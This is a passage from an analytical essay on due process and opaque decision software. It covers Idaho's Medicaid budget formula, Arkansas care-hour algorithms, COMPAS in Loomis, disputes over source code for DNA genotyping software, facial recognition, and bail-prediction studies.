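These rulings apply two decisions of the US Supreme Court. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale sets out both in a later ruling, the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023). *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires a state that wants to reduce someone's benefits to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and an effective chance to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence in person. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies a test for deciding how much procedure a situation demands. Courts weigh:

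1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would take.

The test does not always favour the individual. In *Mathews* itself the government won, and could stop disability payments without holding a hearing first.

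The plaintiffs first had to show that they had property to lose. Idaho argued that nobody could count on last year's amount, because the department reassessed everyone annually, and that a lower budget took nothing away until the state refused an actual service. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected both arguments in 2015. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the court also held that the Medicaid Act requires a notice to give the reasons for the intended action.

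The private interest at stake in the 2011 letters was about as strong as an interest in public benefits can be, since K.W.'s budget determined whether he could stay in his parents' home. The second factor also weighed against the department. A budget could fall because the person needed less help, because the assessor had made a mistake, or because the department had changed the formula. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell which of these happened, and each calls for a different response. If N.R.'s family had learned that her answers were the same as before and the weights were new, they would have known to challenge the formula rather than the assessment.

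On the third factor, the department had little to weigh against giving explanations. Its software already stored a dollar value for every answer and exported the results into the letter automatically. An assessor could explain a changed rating in a few lines. Idaho had a legitimate interest in limiting spending on care, but it could give reasons and still make every reduction that those reasons justified.

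Winmill applied the same factors to two other gaps. Since 2011 the department's managers had been able to raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety". Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and the managers refused requests without saying why. Winmill accepted that writing standards would cost something but expected shorter and more accurate hearings to offset the cost.

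The assessment booklet was a harder case because disclosure could do some damage. Its publisher's vice-president warned of substantial losses from copying and of people "teaching to the test", a form of gaming. Participants could look at particular questions and answers, but they could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. Assessors transferred scores by hand from more than a dozen pages to worksheets and added them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed the harm to the publisher, and that the department could reduce this harm by releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, under a protective order.

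### What disclosure revealed about the formula

With access to the formula, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned the department's analysts under oath, and an expert examined how they had built it. The analysts had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. They discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest the Medicaid number matched nothing in the department's systems, and others contained impossible entries, including a budget of $24 million. They loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733 because the others lacked essential assessment data. The dollar values therefore came from about one record in five. (Winmill's own figure, that 66 percent of the sample went unused, fits the 2,212 records left after the first discards.)

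Idaho replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 cases can be enough to estimate average costs if the lost records resembled the ones that remained, but significance tests don't detect whether some kinds of people were lost more than others. The department's principal research analyst found that the region around Caldwell had far too few records, apparently because it had changed how it kept its database. Winmill added that the many known errors suggested there were also unknown ones.

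The department's own staff estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or several hundred people. Its lawyers pointed out that the average participant used less than the authorised amount. Winmill answered that an average can be satisfactory while hundreds of individuals go without care they need. The department had never counted how many budgets were too low. A manager testified that the department had intended to test the formula regularly but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit, which delayed the formula's repair.

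Until the department abolished the process in 2011, participants could ask officials to reconsider their budgets. The officials raised the budget in 62 percent of these reviews, which is the most quoted figure in the case. The ACLU of Idaho treats each increase as proof that the formula had failed. The figure is strong evidence that review was worth having, but it reveals little about budgets in general, because people with inadequate budgets had more reason to ask for a review, and some officials may have set more generous budgets than the formula did.

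Winmill held that the formula violated due process because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of property arbitrarily, and that better letters could not fix this. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he ordered the department to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly. He also required plans to disclose the booklet, define "health and safety" and find a suitable person to help each participant appeal. In a partial settlement, the department agreed to let participants and the public inspect and copy its methods for setting budgets.

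### Idaho's search for a replacement

In January 2017, Winmill approved a wider settlement that required a new budget system, with 2019 as the target. The department chose the Supports Intensity Scale, a standard assessment owned by a professional association. The department's proposed letter would have listed every item, the participant's rating on each, the scoring key and the price of each service. That is a very full individual explanation by the standards of disputes in this field.

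Dale ruled in August 2023 that it might still be inadequate. Only the user's manual told assessors what to consider when they rated, for instance, how much support a person needs in "interacting with community members". Without the manual, a participant could not effectively cross-examine an assessor who claimed to have followed the rules. She encouraged the parties to agree on conditional access to the manual. As an alternative, she mentioned that independent trained assessors could consult it and testify for participants.

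The association refused to let participants see the manual under any circumstances. It had already given notice in April that it would not renew its contract, and after the ruling it would no longer work with Idaho. Opponents of disclosure often predict that it will drive away suppliers, and in this case it did. Winmill didn't blame the department for choosing the scale. As he notes in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had evaluated it, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be public. But he held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, because it had decided on its own to postpone the new system. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements".

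In late 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert, to help the parties carry out the settlement. The state was still selecting an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In June 2026 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare was still promising participants, on its page *About the KW Lawsuit*, the highest budget they had received since July 2011 until a new system was ready. The same page listed the abandoned scale as the coming replacement.

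### Weekly care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help a disabled person received each week. That year the ARChoices programme gave the decision to an algorithm, Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). A nurse still assesses each person, scoring most activities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent), but the software uses the answers to set the hours. Seven people who sued in state court alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

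Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, had first sued in federal court. Their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas later wrote in *ARChoices*, a guide for other beneficiaries, that the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked. An outside company had programmed it for the state. At the federal trial in October 2016, the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client.

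This mismatch is the clearest sign of a software error in the Arkansas litigation, but it cannot alone establish whether the fault was in the company's code or in the answers someone had entered. Either way, Jacobs could hardly have discovered it from a letter. A table of her scores and hours would have repeated the software's result, and only someone who knew how RUGs was supposed to work could tell that it was wrong.

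Jacobs won her claim about the notices and obtained a permanent injunction, according to *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas. She lost her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, although Winmill had accepted a similar claim about "health and safety" in Idaho seven months earlier. The Arkansas court had also declined to stop the state from using its assessment tool. The state therefore had to explain its decisions better but could keep making them by formula.

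A state court struck down the rule itself on a different ground. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial judge ruled in May 2018 that the department had not met the notice requirements for adopting a regulation, because it had told the public too little about the nature and significance of the new method. The judge barred the method only until the department adopted it properly. A new rule took effect on October 1, 2018, and the judge lifted the injunction. In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019). No court decided how many hours a correct formula would have given the seven plaintiffs.

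Disputes over the programme continued. Ginger Elder lost her place in ARChoices through a March 2019 notice, but the department withdrew the decision in June 2020 and gave her about 30 hours of care a week. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Elder v. Putnam* (2021) records her argument that this did not compensate her for the care she had missed. In late 2025 the state invited comments on the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals* (2025), which set out the assessments and "tier logic" for ARChoices and other programmes. Arkansas still uses formal scoring, but people can now object to the written rules before they take effect.

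### The case for the formulas

When Legal Aid suggested that Arkansas could go back to nurses' discretion, a federal Medicaid official wrote in an email, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The concern is reasonable, because two nurses may give the same person different hours, and someone with a strict nurse has no fixed standard to appeal to. A formula gives the same hours for the same answers, but assessors may still answer differently. In Idaho, an assessor has to choose between "assistance" and "total support", and part of the old inconsistency may move to that choice.

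A formula also leaves more to inspect than a nurse's intuition does. In Idaho, experts could recover the records, count the missing ones and examine what the rest implied. Defenders of the formulas could fairly say that the lawsuits exposed so many faults partly because the decisions could now be checked. The nurses may have made just as many mistakes without leaving evidence of them.

Control of spending is the other main defence, and Winmill largely accepted it. He wrote that no state benefit comes without budgetary limits, and he refused to rule that every cut in medically necessary services unlawfully puts people at risk of ending up in an institution. The plaintiffs later asked him to have budgets set by officially approved care plans during the transition, with the old formula as an option. The department warned that this could raise costs and lead to waiting lists, and he refused the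 request in March 2025. When current participants receive more than the state has planned for, other people can be kept out of the programme.

### Who found the errors

Court-ordered documents, sworn testimony and a statistician's analysis revealed the errors in the Idaho formula. By 2016 the plaintiffs' legal bill was $400,234, which the department had to pay. The federal case in Arkansas cost $8,007 for depositions and $151,560 in legal fees, of which the state had to pay half, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. These cases support disclosing how a system works, with experts to examine it, more than they support explaining individual decisions. They also fit a survey of 168 disputes in which challengers without access to evidence almost never won, although Stewart (2026) warns in *Beyond Explanation* that selection effects probably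 account for much of the pattern.

People also did not need an explanation to suspect that something was wrong. A family that loses $30,000 of care in one year will look for a lawyer. Individual explanations should matter more when an error is too small to alarm anyone, or when someone has always received too little and so has no better year for comparison.

Letters are most useful for catching mistakes in the inputs. A man's sister knows whether he can dress himself, which an expert examining the records of thousands of strangers cannot know. The evidence for this is thin, because neither lawsuit produced a count of the mistakes people found once the letters improved.

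Many people in the Idaho programme could not have used even a good letter without help. Almost 39 percent had no legal guardian or conservator in 2015. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Collecting documents and finding witnesses took many hours, and the hearing took another two to four. When asked how the department made sure that someone without family, a guardian or a willing volunteer could appeal, one of its managers answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The department has since agreed to train and pay people to help with appeals, which is similar to what Vredenburgh's proposal for free advocates would require.

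People can lose care they need even when a formula has no errors. If Idaho had used all 3,512 records and tested the result every year, its legislature could still have decided to spend less, and K.W.'s budget could still have been $72,149.30. His family would then have learned from an accurate letter that the arithmetic was right and that they would need to persuade a legislator to change the budget.

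## Secret software in American criminal courts

In the Idaho home-care case, a trade-secret claim did not stop the plaintiffs from examining the formula. Such claims have been more successful in criminal courts, where people can lose their liberty. Some defendants want to know why their risk score was high. Others face evidence that software produced, usually by analyzing DNA, and want their own expert to inspect the program.

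### Eric Loomis and the COMPAS score

According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences because they believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the dropped charges. The judge believed the prosecution's version and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

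Before the sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, and Wisconsin's department adopted it statewide in 2012. The program uses information from a person's criminal file and an interview. Its risk section scores the person from 1 to 10 on misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. As far as outsiders can tell, COMPAS is a fixed statistical formula, not a machine-learning system that keeps adjusting itself. Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

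Besides the three bars, the report showed Loomis 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, so he could have caught a false entry. He couldn't see which answers had raised his scores, by how much, or with whom the program had compared him. The judge knew no more than Loomis did. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, testified that the court could not tell whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

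In the background report, the corrections department warned against using risk scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. At sentencing, the judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

### Why the court allowed the score

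Loomis argued that using the score violated due process in three ways: he could not check its accuracy, it was based on the behaviour of a group, and it took his sex into account.

On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as his judge, and that he could correct the answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were too high. This reply addresses the formula's inputs and outputs, but not the calculation between them. If COMPAS gave old arrests too much weight, Loomis had no way to find out. The justices also acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population.

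The second argument partly persuaded the justices. COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that a sentence based mainly on such a score could breach the right to an individual sentence, but they thought the score gave the judge fuller information when it was one factor among several.

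How COMPAS used sex is the clearest example of what secrecy can hide. Loomis argued that the program counted being male as a risk factor. The state believed that it scored men and women the same way, then ranked each person against others of the same sex. Men reoffend more often on average, so counting sex as a risk factor would raise a man's score, while ranking him only against other men would tend to lower it. The court never established which method COMPAS used. It still held that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

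All the justices voted to uphold the sentence. They barred judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating it as the deciding factor on whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. A judge must also state other reasons that independently support the sentence. Finally, every background report containing a COMPAS assessment must carry written cautions:

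- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot single out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and its operators must keep updating it as populations change.
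- Northpointe built it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely on" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS, but relying on it would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. She also thought the court understood COMPAS too poorly and wrote that it "needed all the help it could get." The justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe.

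### Warnings in place of an explanation

The cautions are a limited form of system disclosure. They are addressed to the judge and are the same in every file, so Loomis could have learned nothing from them about his own score. They don't help the judge much either. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much, and can hardly lower it because of his race.

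The sentencing is some evidence that a warning may achieve little. The judge had a written instruction not to use the COMPAS score to decide whether to send Loomis to prison, but he cited the score when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the instruction as proof that he knew the tool's limits. He later said that COMPAS had only reinforced his view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it, and the justices concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may be right, since Loomis had a long record. But he was defending his own sentence, and people can't easily tell what they would have decided without information they had already read.

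One judge's account doesn't show how judges in general use scores. The experiments with recruiters and hotel reviews suggest that people can ignore good advice or make less effort because they have it. A printed caution might reduce the second problem but make the first worse.

The duty to give independent reasons is worth more to a defendant. Loomis can dispute what a judge says about his record on supervision, and a higher court can check it against the file. The duty is close to Buijsman's proposal that a human should be able to explain the final decision without the opaque tool. But it raises the question of what the score is for, if the other reasons must be sufficient without it. The justices said the score could help to divert low-risk people from prison, and to set conditions such as drug tests, electronic monitoring or how often someone reports to an officer. In those decisions the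 score may well change the result, and the person affected still can't learn why it was high.

### What a defendant disputes about DNA software

A defendant who disputes a DNA match needs an expert to find out whether the program that calculated it works, rather than an explanation of why the match counts against him.

With a clean sample from one person, an analyst compares the lengths of DNA fragments at a fixed set of locations, called loci. The variants found there are alleles. A swab from a gun may contain traces from several people. Their alleles overlap, some fail to show up, and stray ones appear from contamination. Probabilistic genotyping software models these effects and calculates a likelihood ratio:

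LR = P(data | the defendant contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if he didn't, not that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he touched the gun. If 10,000 other people were equally likely to have touched it, the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against his having done so, and this evidence reduces them to 10 to 1 against. Most of the programs at issue in court are statistical models with rules and assumptions written by people, not machine-learning systems trained on old cases.

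Experts can't look up the correct ratio for a sample, even one they mixed themselves. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that confidence in a program therefore depends on whether its model is appropriate and its code is well made. They found that New York City's own program did not do what its developers had told the courts it did.

### Inside New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

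New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in 2010 and used it in about 1,350 investigations between 2011 and 2017. For more than five years it refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a court order requiring them to keep it confidential. In July 2016 the federal judge Valerie Caproni found the code relevant in *U.S. v. Johnson* and arranged for a confidential review, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She later lifted the confidentiality order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which put the code online, according to its article *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

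The experts found a function that the office had never disclosed. FST calculates a likelihood ratio at each of 15 loci and multiplies them together. At each locus, the function added up the frequencies of the sample's alleles in each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97 percent in any of them, the program dropped that locus without recording this in its report. Suppose that 14 loci together give a ratio of 400, and the last one points away from the defendant with a ratio of 0.05. The correct product is 20, which the office described as "moderate" support for the prosecution. Without the last locus it is 400, or "strong" support. A dropped locus could equally have pointed towards the defendant, in which case dropping it would have lowered the ratio.

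The office introduced FST in April 2011, soon took it offline for repairs, and put it back into use in June with this change. It didn't report the change to the state commission that had approved the program. In 2017 one of the office's assistant directors swore that no report was necessary because the change did not affect the method.

Matthews and colleagues measured the effect by running FST with the function on and off. The function dropped data in 104 of the 439 test mixtures from the office's own validation study. The verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixture. The team then compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed. In these 28,000 comparisons, the function turned four correct exclusions into false links and five false links into correct exclusions. Their table of labels shows 73 changes that favoured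 the innocent person and 43 that went against them.

These results don't support the claim, common in later court papers, that the function was generally biased towards guilt. Matthews and colleagues found no sign of a deliberate attempt to hurt the defence, only a sloppy repair. The finding is still serious because the courts were receiving results from a different program than the one the commission had approved, and anyone harmed by a dropped locus had no way to know. The office's validation study could not have revealed the change because it was done before the change was made.

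### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found two guns and a ski mask. The swabs from the guns were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh that makes the program TrueAllele. The program's results linked Pickett to one gun and the mask but did not link the other man to anything.

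New Jersey courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a *Frye* hearing. Under the *Frye* test, scientific evidence is admissible if scientists in the relevant field generally accept the method. Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder, testified for two days. Before questioning him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code and the records of its testing, bugs and changes.

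According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the company offered to let an expert read the code on an isolated computer, under video surveillance, and take notes by hand. Any breach would bring an automatic $1,000,000 penalty. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's systems engineer, replied that he needed to run and test the program as well as read it, and to consult specialists in biology and statistics. The trial judge refused his request, and the appeal judges reversed that decision in February 2021.

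They held that a defendant may have the code and development records, under an order protecting their confidentiality, if he shows a particular need for them. A judge has to consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's property;
4. any other relevant facts of the case.

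Much of the opinion concerns the evidence that TrueAllele was reliable. The state pointed to 36 validation studies, seven of them published in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven. In 2016, a group of presidential science advisers had called for independent evaluation of whether such methods were valid and, separately, whether the software implemented them correctly. Nobody had independently evaluated TrueAllele's implementation. The state also cited a long line of rulings from elsewhere, which the judges called a "house of cards" because many of them relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that had itself relied on Perlin's testimony and two of his studies.

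The court could draw on an earlier New Jersey case, in which the state's highest court in 2008 ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose its code, and reviewers found significant errors. The judges' argument from STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, was weaker. They cited its coding faults as a reason for code review but conceded that testing had revealed them first. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

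### The argument for secrecy

Perlin argues on commercial grounds that the code should stay secret because it contains the company's engineering knowledge. He told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, so a leaked copy would be worth money to them. A patent covers TrueAllele but does not disclose the code. If every defendant could demand the code, investors would have less reason to pay for the next program, and laboratories might have to go back to human judgement on complex mixtures.

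The scientific argument is stronger, because it applies even if nobody would steal the code. Laboratories can run a program on mixtures of known composition and count how often it links someone who did not contribute. A jury needs that error rate, and nobody can get it by reading code. A flaw too small to affect the results would matter to an engineer but not to a defendant. On this view, validation gives the court better information than inspection would, without disclosing the code.

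New York's highest court accepted a version of this in 2022. Two years earlier it had held, by a slim majority, that a judge should not have admitted results from a simpler program without a full hearing (*The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, 2022). John Wakefield had received such a hearing on TrueAllele. The trial judge considered peer-reviewed studies, the program's use by government laboratories and its admission by courts in three other states (Quimbee, *People v. Wakefield*). In *People v Wakefield* (2022), the Court of Appeals upheld the trial judge's finding that the method was generally accepted. It also held that the defence had no right to the source code, either for the hearing or to confront the witnesses at trial. A concurring opinion suggested that a later defendant might obtain the code under a protective order (New York Appellate Digest,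 2022).

The most recent federal decision, the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (March 2026), goes further in the same direction. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA. The court considered this evidence under the federal *Daubert* test, in which judges consider, among other things, whether a method can be tested and has a known error rate. By then there were 42 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed. According to the National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026), five unaffiliated programs had produced a similar ratio. TrueAllele's false-positive rate was 0.005 percent, compared with 2 to 6 percent for human analysts. The court found this independent testing sufficient and refused Anderson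 the code.

### Protective orders, testing and procurement

The simplest reply to the commercial argument is a protective order, which lets an expert examine the code and penalizes anyone who leaks it. Companies in civil lawsuits have exchanged secrets under such orders for years. At the New Jersey hearing, the state's lawyers conceded that disclosure would not harm their case, and the remaining dispute was mostly about its conditions. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years is not a strong objection either, since a reviewer who can run the program can concentrate on the parts that matter.

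Disclosure does not seem to have driven TrueAllele out of the market. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists protective orders from a Virginia court in December 2020 and from the trial court in *Pickett* in March 2021. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings in seventeen states and five federal districts that admitted TrueAllele results. The publisher that left Idaho over its assessment manual is a counterexample, but it feared that participants would see the manual, whereas the DNA cases involve disclosure to one or two experts bound to confidentiality.

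FST undermines the commercial argument for secrecy in another way. A city agency wrote the software with public money and had no competitors, yet kept the code secret for years. Besides protecting companies from theft, secrecy can protect an institution from embarrassment.

The scientific argument is harder to answer and has grown stronger since *Pickett*. In 2021 the defence could say that people connected with the company or with law enforcement had taken part in nearly all the validation studies. Agreement among five separately written programs is much better evidence, because their developers are unlikely to have made the same coding mistake. Matthews and colleagues had proposed this kind of comparison.

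Testing still has limits, because a program can handle every test mixture correctly and fail on a combination that nobody tried. Developers also keep changing the program. Quimbee mentions 25 versions of TrueAllele, and in *Pickett* the technology group Upturn argued that the version used was newer than every validation study the state had cited. An error rate from an earlier version is informative, but a small later change can matter, as it did with FST. Reviewers could check much of this by using a log of changes and rerunning the old tests, without reading all the code.

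Different programs may also share an assumption that is false in a particular case. Most, for example, assume that the people in a DNA mixture are unrelated. According to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a federal judge in 2025 excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, because the laboratory could not reliably handle such a complex problem and the government had not given it the necessary facts. Reading the source code would not have revealed who had used the comforter.

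None of this helps much with COMPAS. A laboratory can mix two people's DNA and see whether a program identifies them, but no experiment can show whether Loomis was a high risk. Validating a risk score measures only its average accuracy across a group, so it cannot replace an explanation of why one person's score was high. The formula may also be short enough to copy from a page, which gives Northpointe a real reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights from a defence expert under a protective order.

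Matthews and colleagues would intervene earlier, when a public laboratory buys its software. The buyer could insist on open code, a public list of known bugs, test plans and permission for outsiders to publish their results, which some contracts now forbid. A government that is about to pay has more bargaining power than a defendant with a court-appointed lawyer, and one negotiation would benefit everyone whose sample the program analyzes. But laboratories might pay more or have fewer products to choose from.

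American courts remain divided on access. In February 2026 a Georgia trial court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code, according to Cybergenetics. The company's founder has since pointed out in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* that the company has previously let defence experts review the code. Even after reviewing the code, the defence may fail to keep the evidence out. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey admitted STRmix results although the defence had obtained a limited review of the code and argued that the program was unreliable.

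### Facial recognition in State v. Arteaga

*State v. Arteaga* (2023) extended the reasoning of *Pickett* to a machine-learning technology. After an armed robbery in New Jersey, investigators sent surveillance images to the New York police, whose facial recognition search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, and the Appellate Division ruled that he was entitled to information about the program, its reliability and how the police had used it.

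Facial recognition differs from DNA software in that a jury may never hear about it. The program gives the police a name, and the evidence at trial is a witness who identifies the face. If the program has picked an innocent man who looks like the robber, the witness may well make the same mistake. Often the most useful things to disclose are the image the police searched with, any edits they made to it, and the other candidates the program returned. A lawyer doesn't need to understand how a neural network compares faces to show a jury that the program ranked another man higher.

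### Idaho's law on pretrial scores

A 2019 Idaho statute requires that the public be able to inspect, audit and test the data and records behind each pretrial risk assessment tool. Defendants may review all the calculations and data used for their own scores. Neither the builder nor the user of a tool may invoke trade secrecy to block a request for this information in a criminal case.

The law combines system disclosure with an individual explanation. Under it, Owen could get the checklist with his points filled in and see that another man's arrest had added to his total, and a researcher could test whether the points predict anything. This takes little work for a fixed checklist. A court using a neural network would also have to disclose the network's data and calculations, but Owen could not follow them, and the statute doesn't require anyone to explain them in terms he could understand.

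No published study seems to have examined how many defendants have asked for their calculations under the law, how many scores changed as a result, or whether any supplier stopped selling in Idaho. The 2019 ban on trade-secret claims also does not apply after the trial, so it does not cover the tools that sort offenders into low-, moderate- and high-risk groups for sentencing. A separate Idaho law, which the Wisconsin justices cited in *Loomis*, requires many presentence reports to include reoffending rates for those groups.

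## Bail and reoffending predictions, and whether explanation costs accuracy

Opponents of a right to explanation can accept that Idaho's law would help Owen correct his score and still object to using a checklist. If a model that nobody can explain predicts better, a court that insists on an explainable one will jail more people who would have caused no harm, or release more people who miss their trials or commit crimes.

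The objection is that, for the same number of people in jail, using an explainable method could lead to more missed court dates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court can detain 200 of every 1,000 defendants. If a neural network picks the 200, 120 of the other 800 later miss a court date, compared with 136 if the best available checklist picks them. Using the checklist therefore leads to 16 more missed court dates per 1,000 defendants. The court could bring the number back down to 120 by detaining more people, perhaps 230 instead of 200.

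The objection therefore depends on the best opaque model being more accurate than the best interpretable one. Evidence that software predicts better than judges doesn't establish this, because a checklist may also predict better than judges.

### Bail decisions in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated how much could be gained from better predictions, based on about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Its machine-learning model used gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the results of so many small decision trees that nobody can follow the whole calculation.

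The main difficulty was that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others, although they receive similar cases more or less at random. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers remove the ten defendants whom the model ranks as riskiest from the lenient judge's 90. If five of those ten missed court, 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. The model has then done better at the same jailing rate, and the comparison uses only released defendants, whose outcomes are known.

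This comparison can be used only to test policies that jail more people than the lenient judge did. To simulate a policy that also releases people whom judges jailed, the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. Those estimates could be wrong if judges had noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people before trial, or reduced pretrial jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time. The word "crime" is misleading here because the main measure was primarily failure to appear in court, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). However, the simulations also showed reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

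Judges did especially badly with high-risk defendants. The stricter judges jailed additional people from the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. A model that only predicted what judges would decide also did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. This suggests that part of the gain came from consistency, since such a model copies the judges' usual priorities without their variation from case to case. Ashesh Rambachan's later study of the city's judges more cautiously estimates that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

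The New York results show that judges' bad predictions keep many people in jail unnecessarily. They don't show that a better method has to be opaque, because they compare an algorithm with judges, and a checklist would also apply the same rules to every defendant.

### Rearrest predictions from two facts

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS, the secret formula behind Eric Loomis's risk scores, predicted reoffending better than people with no legal experience. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), they gave internet workers short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants, listing each person's sex, age and criminal history. The workers guessed who would commit another offence within two years. Their pooled answers were right in 67 percent of cases and COMPAS was right in 65.2 percent, a difference that was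 not statistically significant.

Dressel and Farid also built their own formulas. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression using the seven facts the workers saw was right 66.6 percent of the time. A version using only two of those facts, age and the number of earlier convictions, had almost the same accuracy and bias as the much longer COMPAS.

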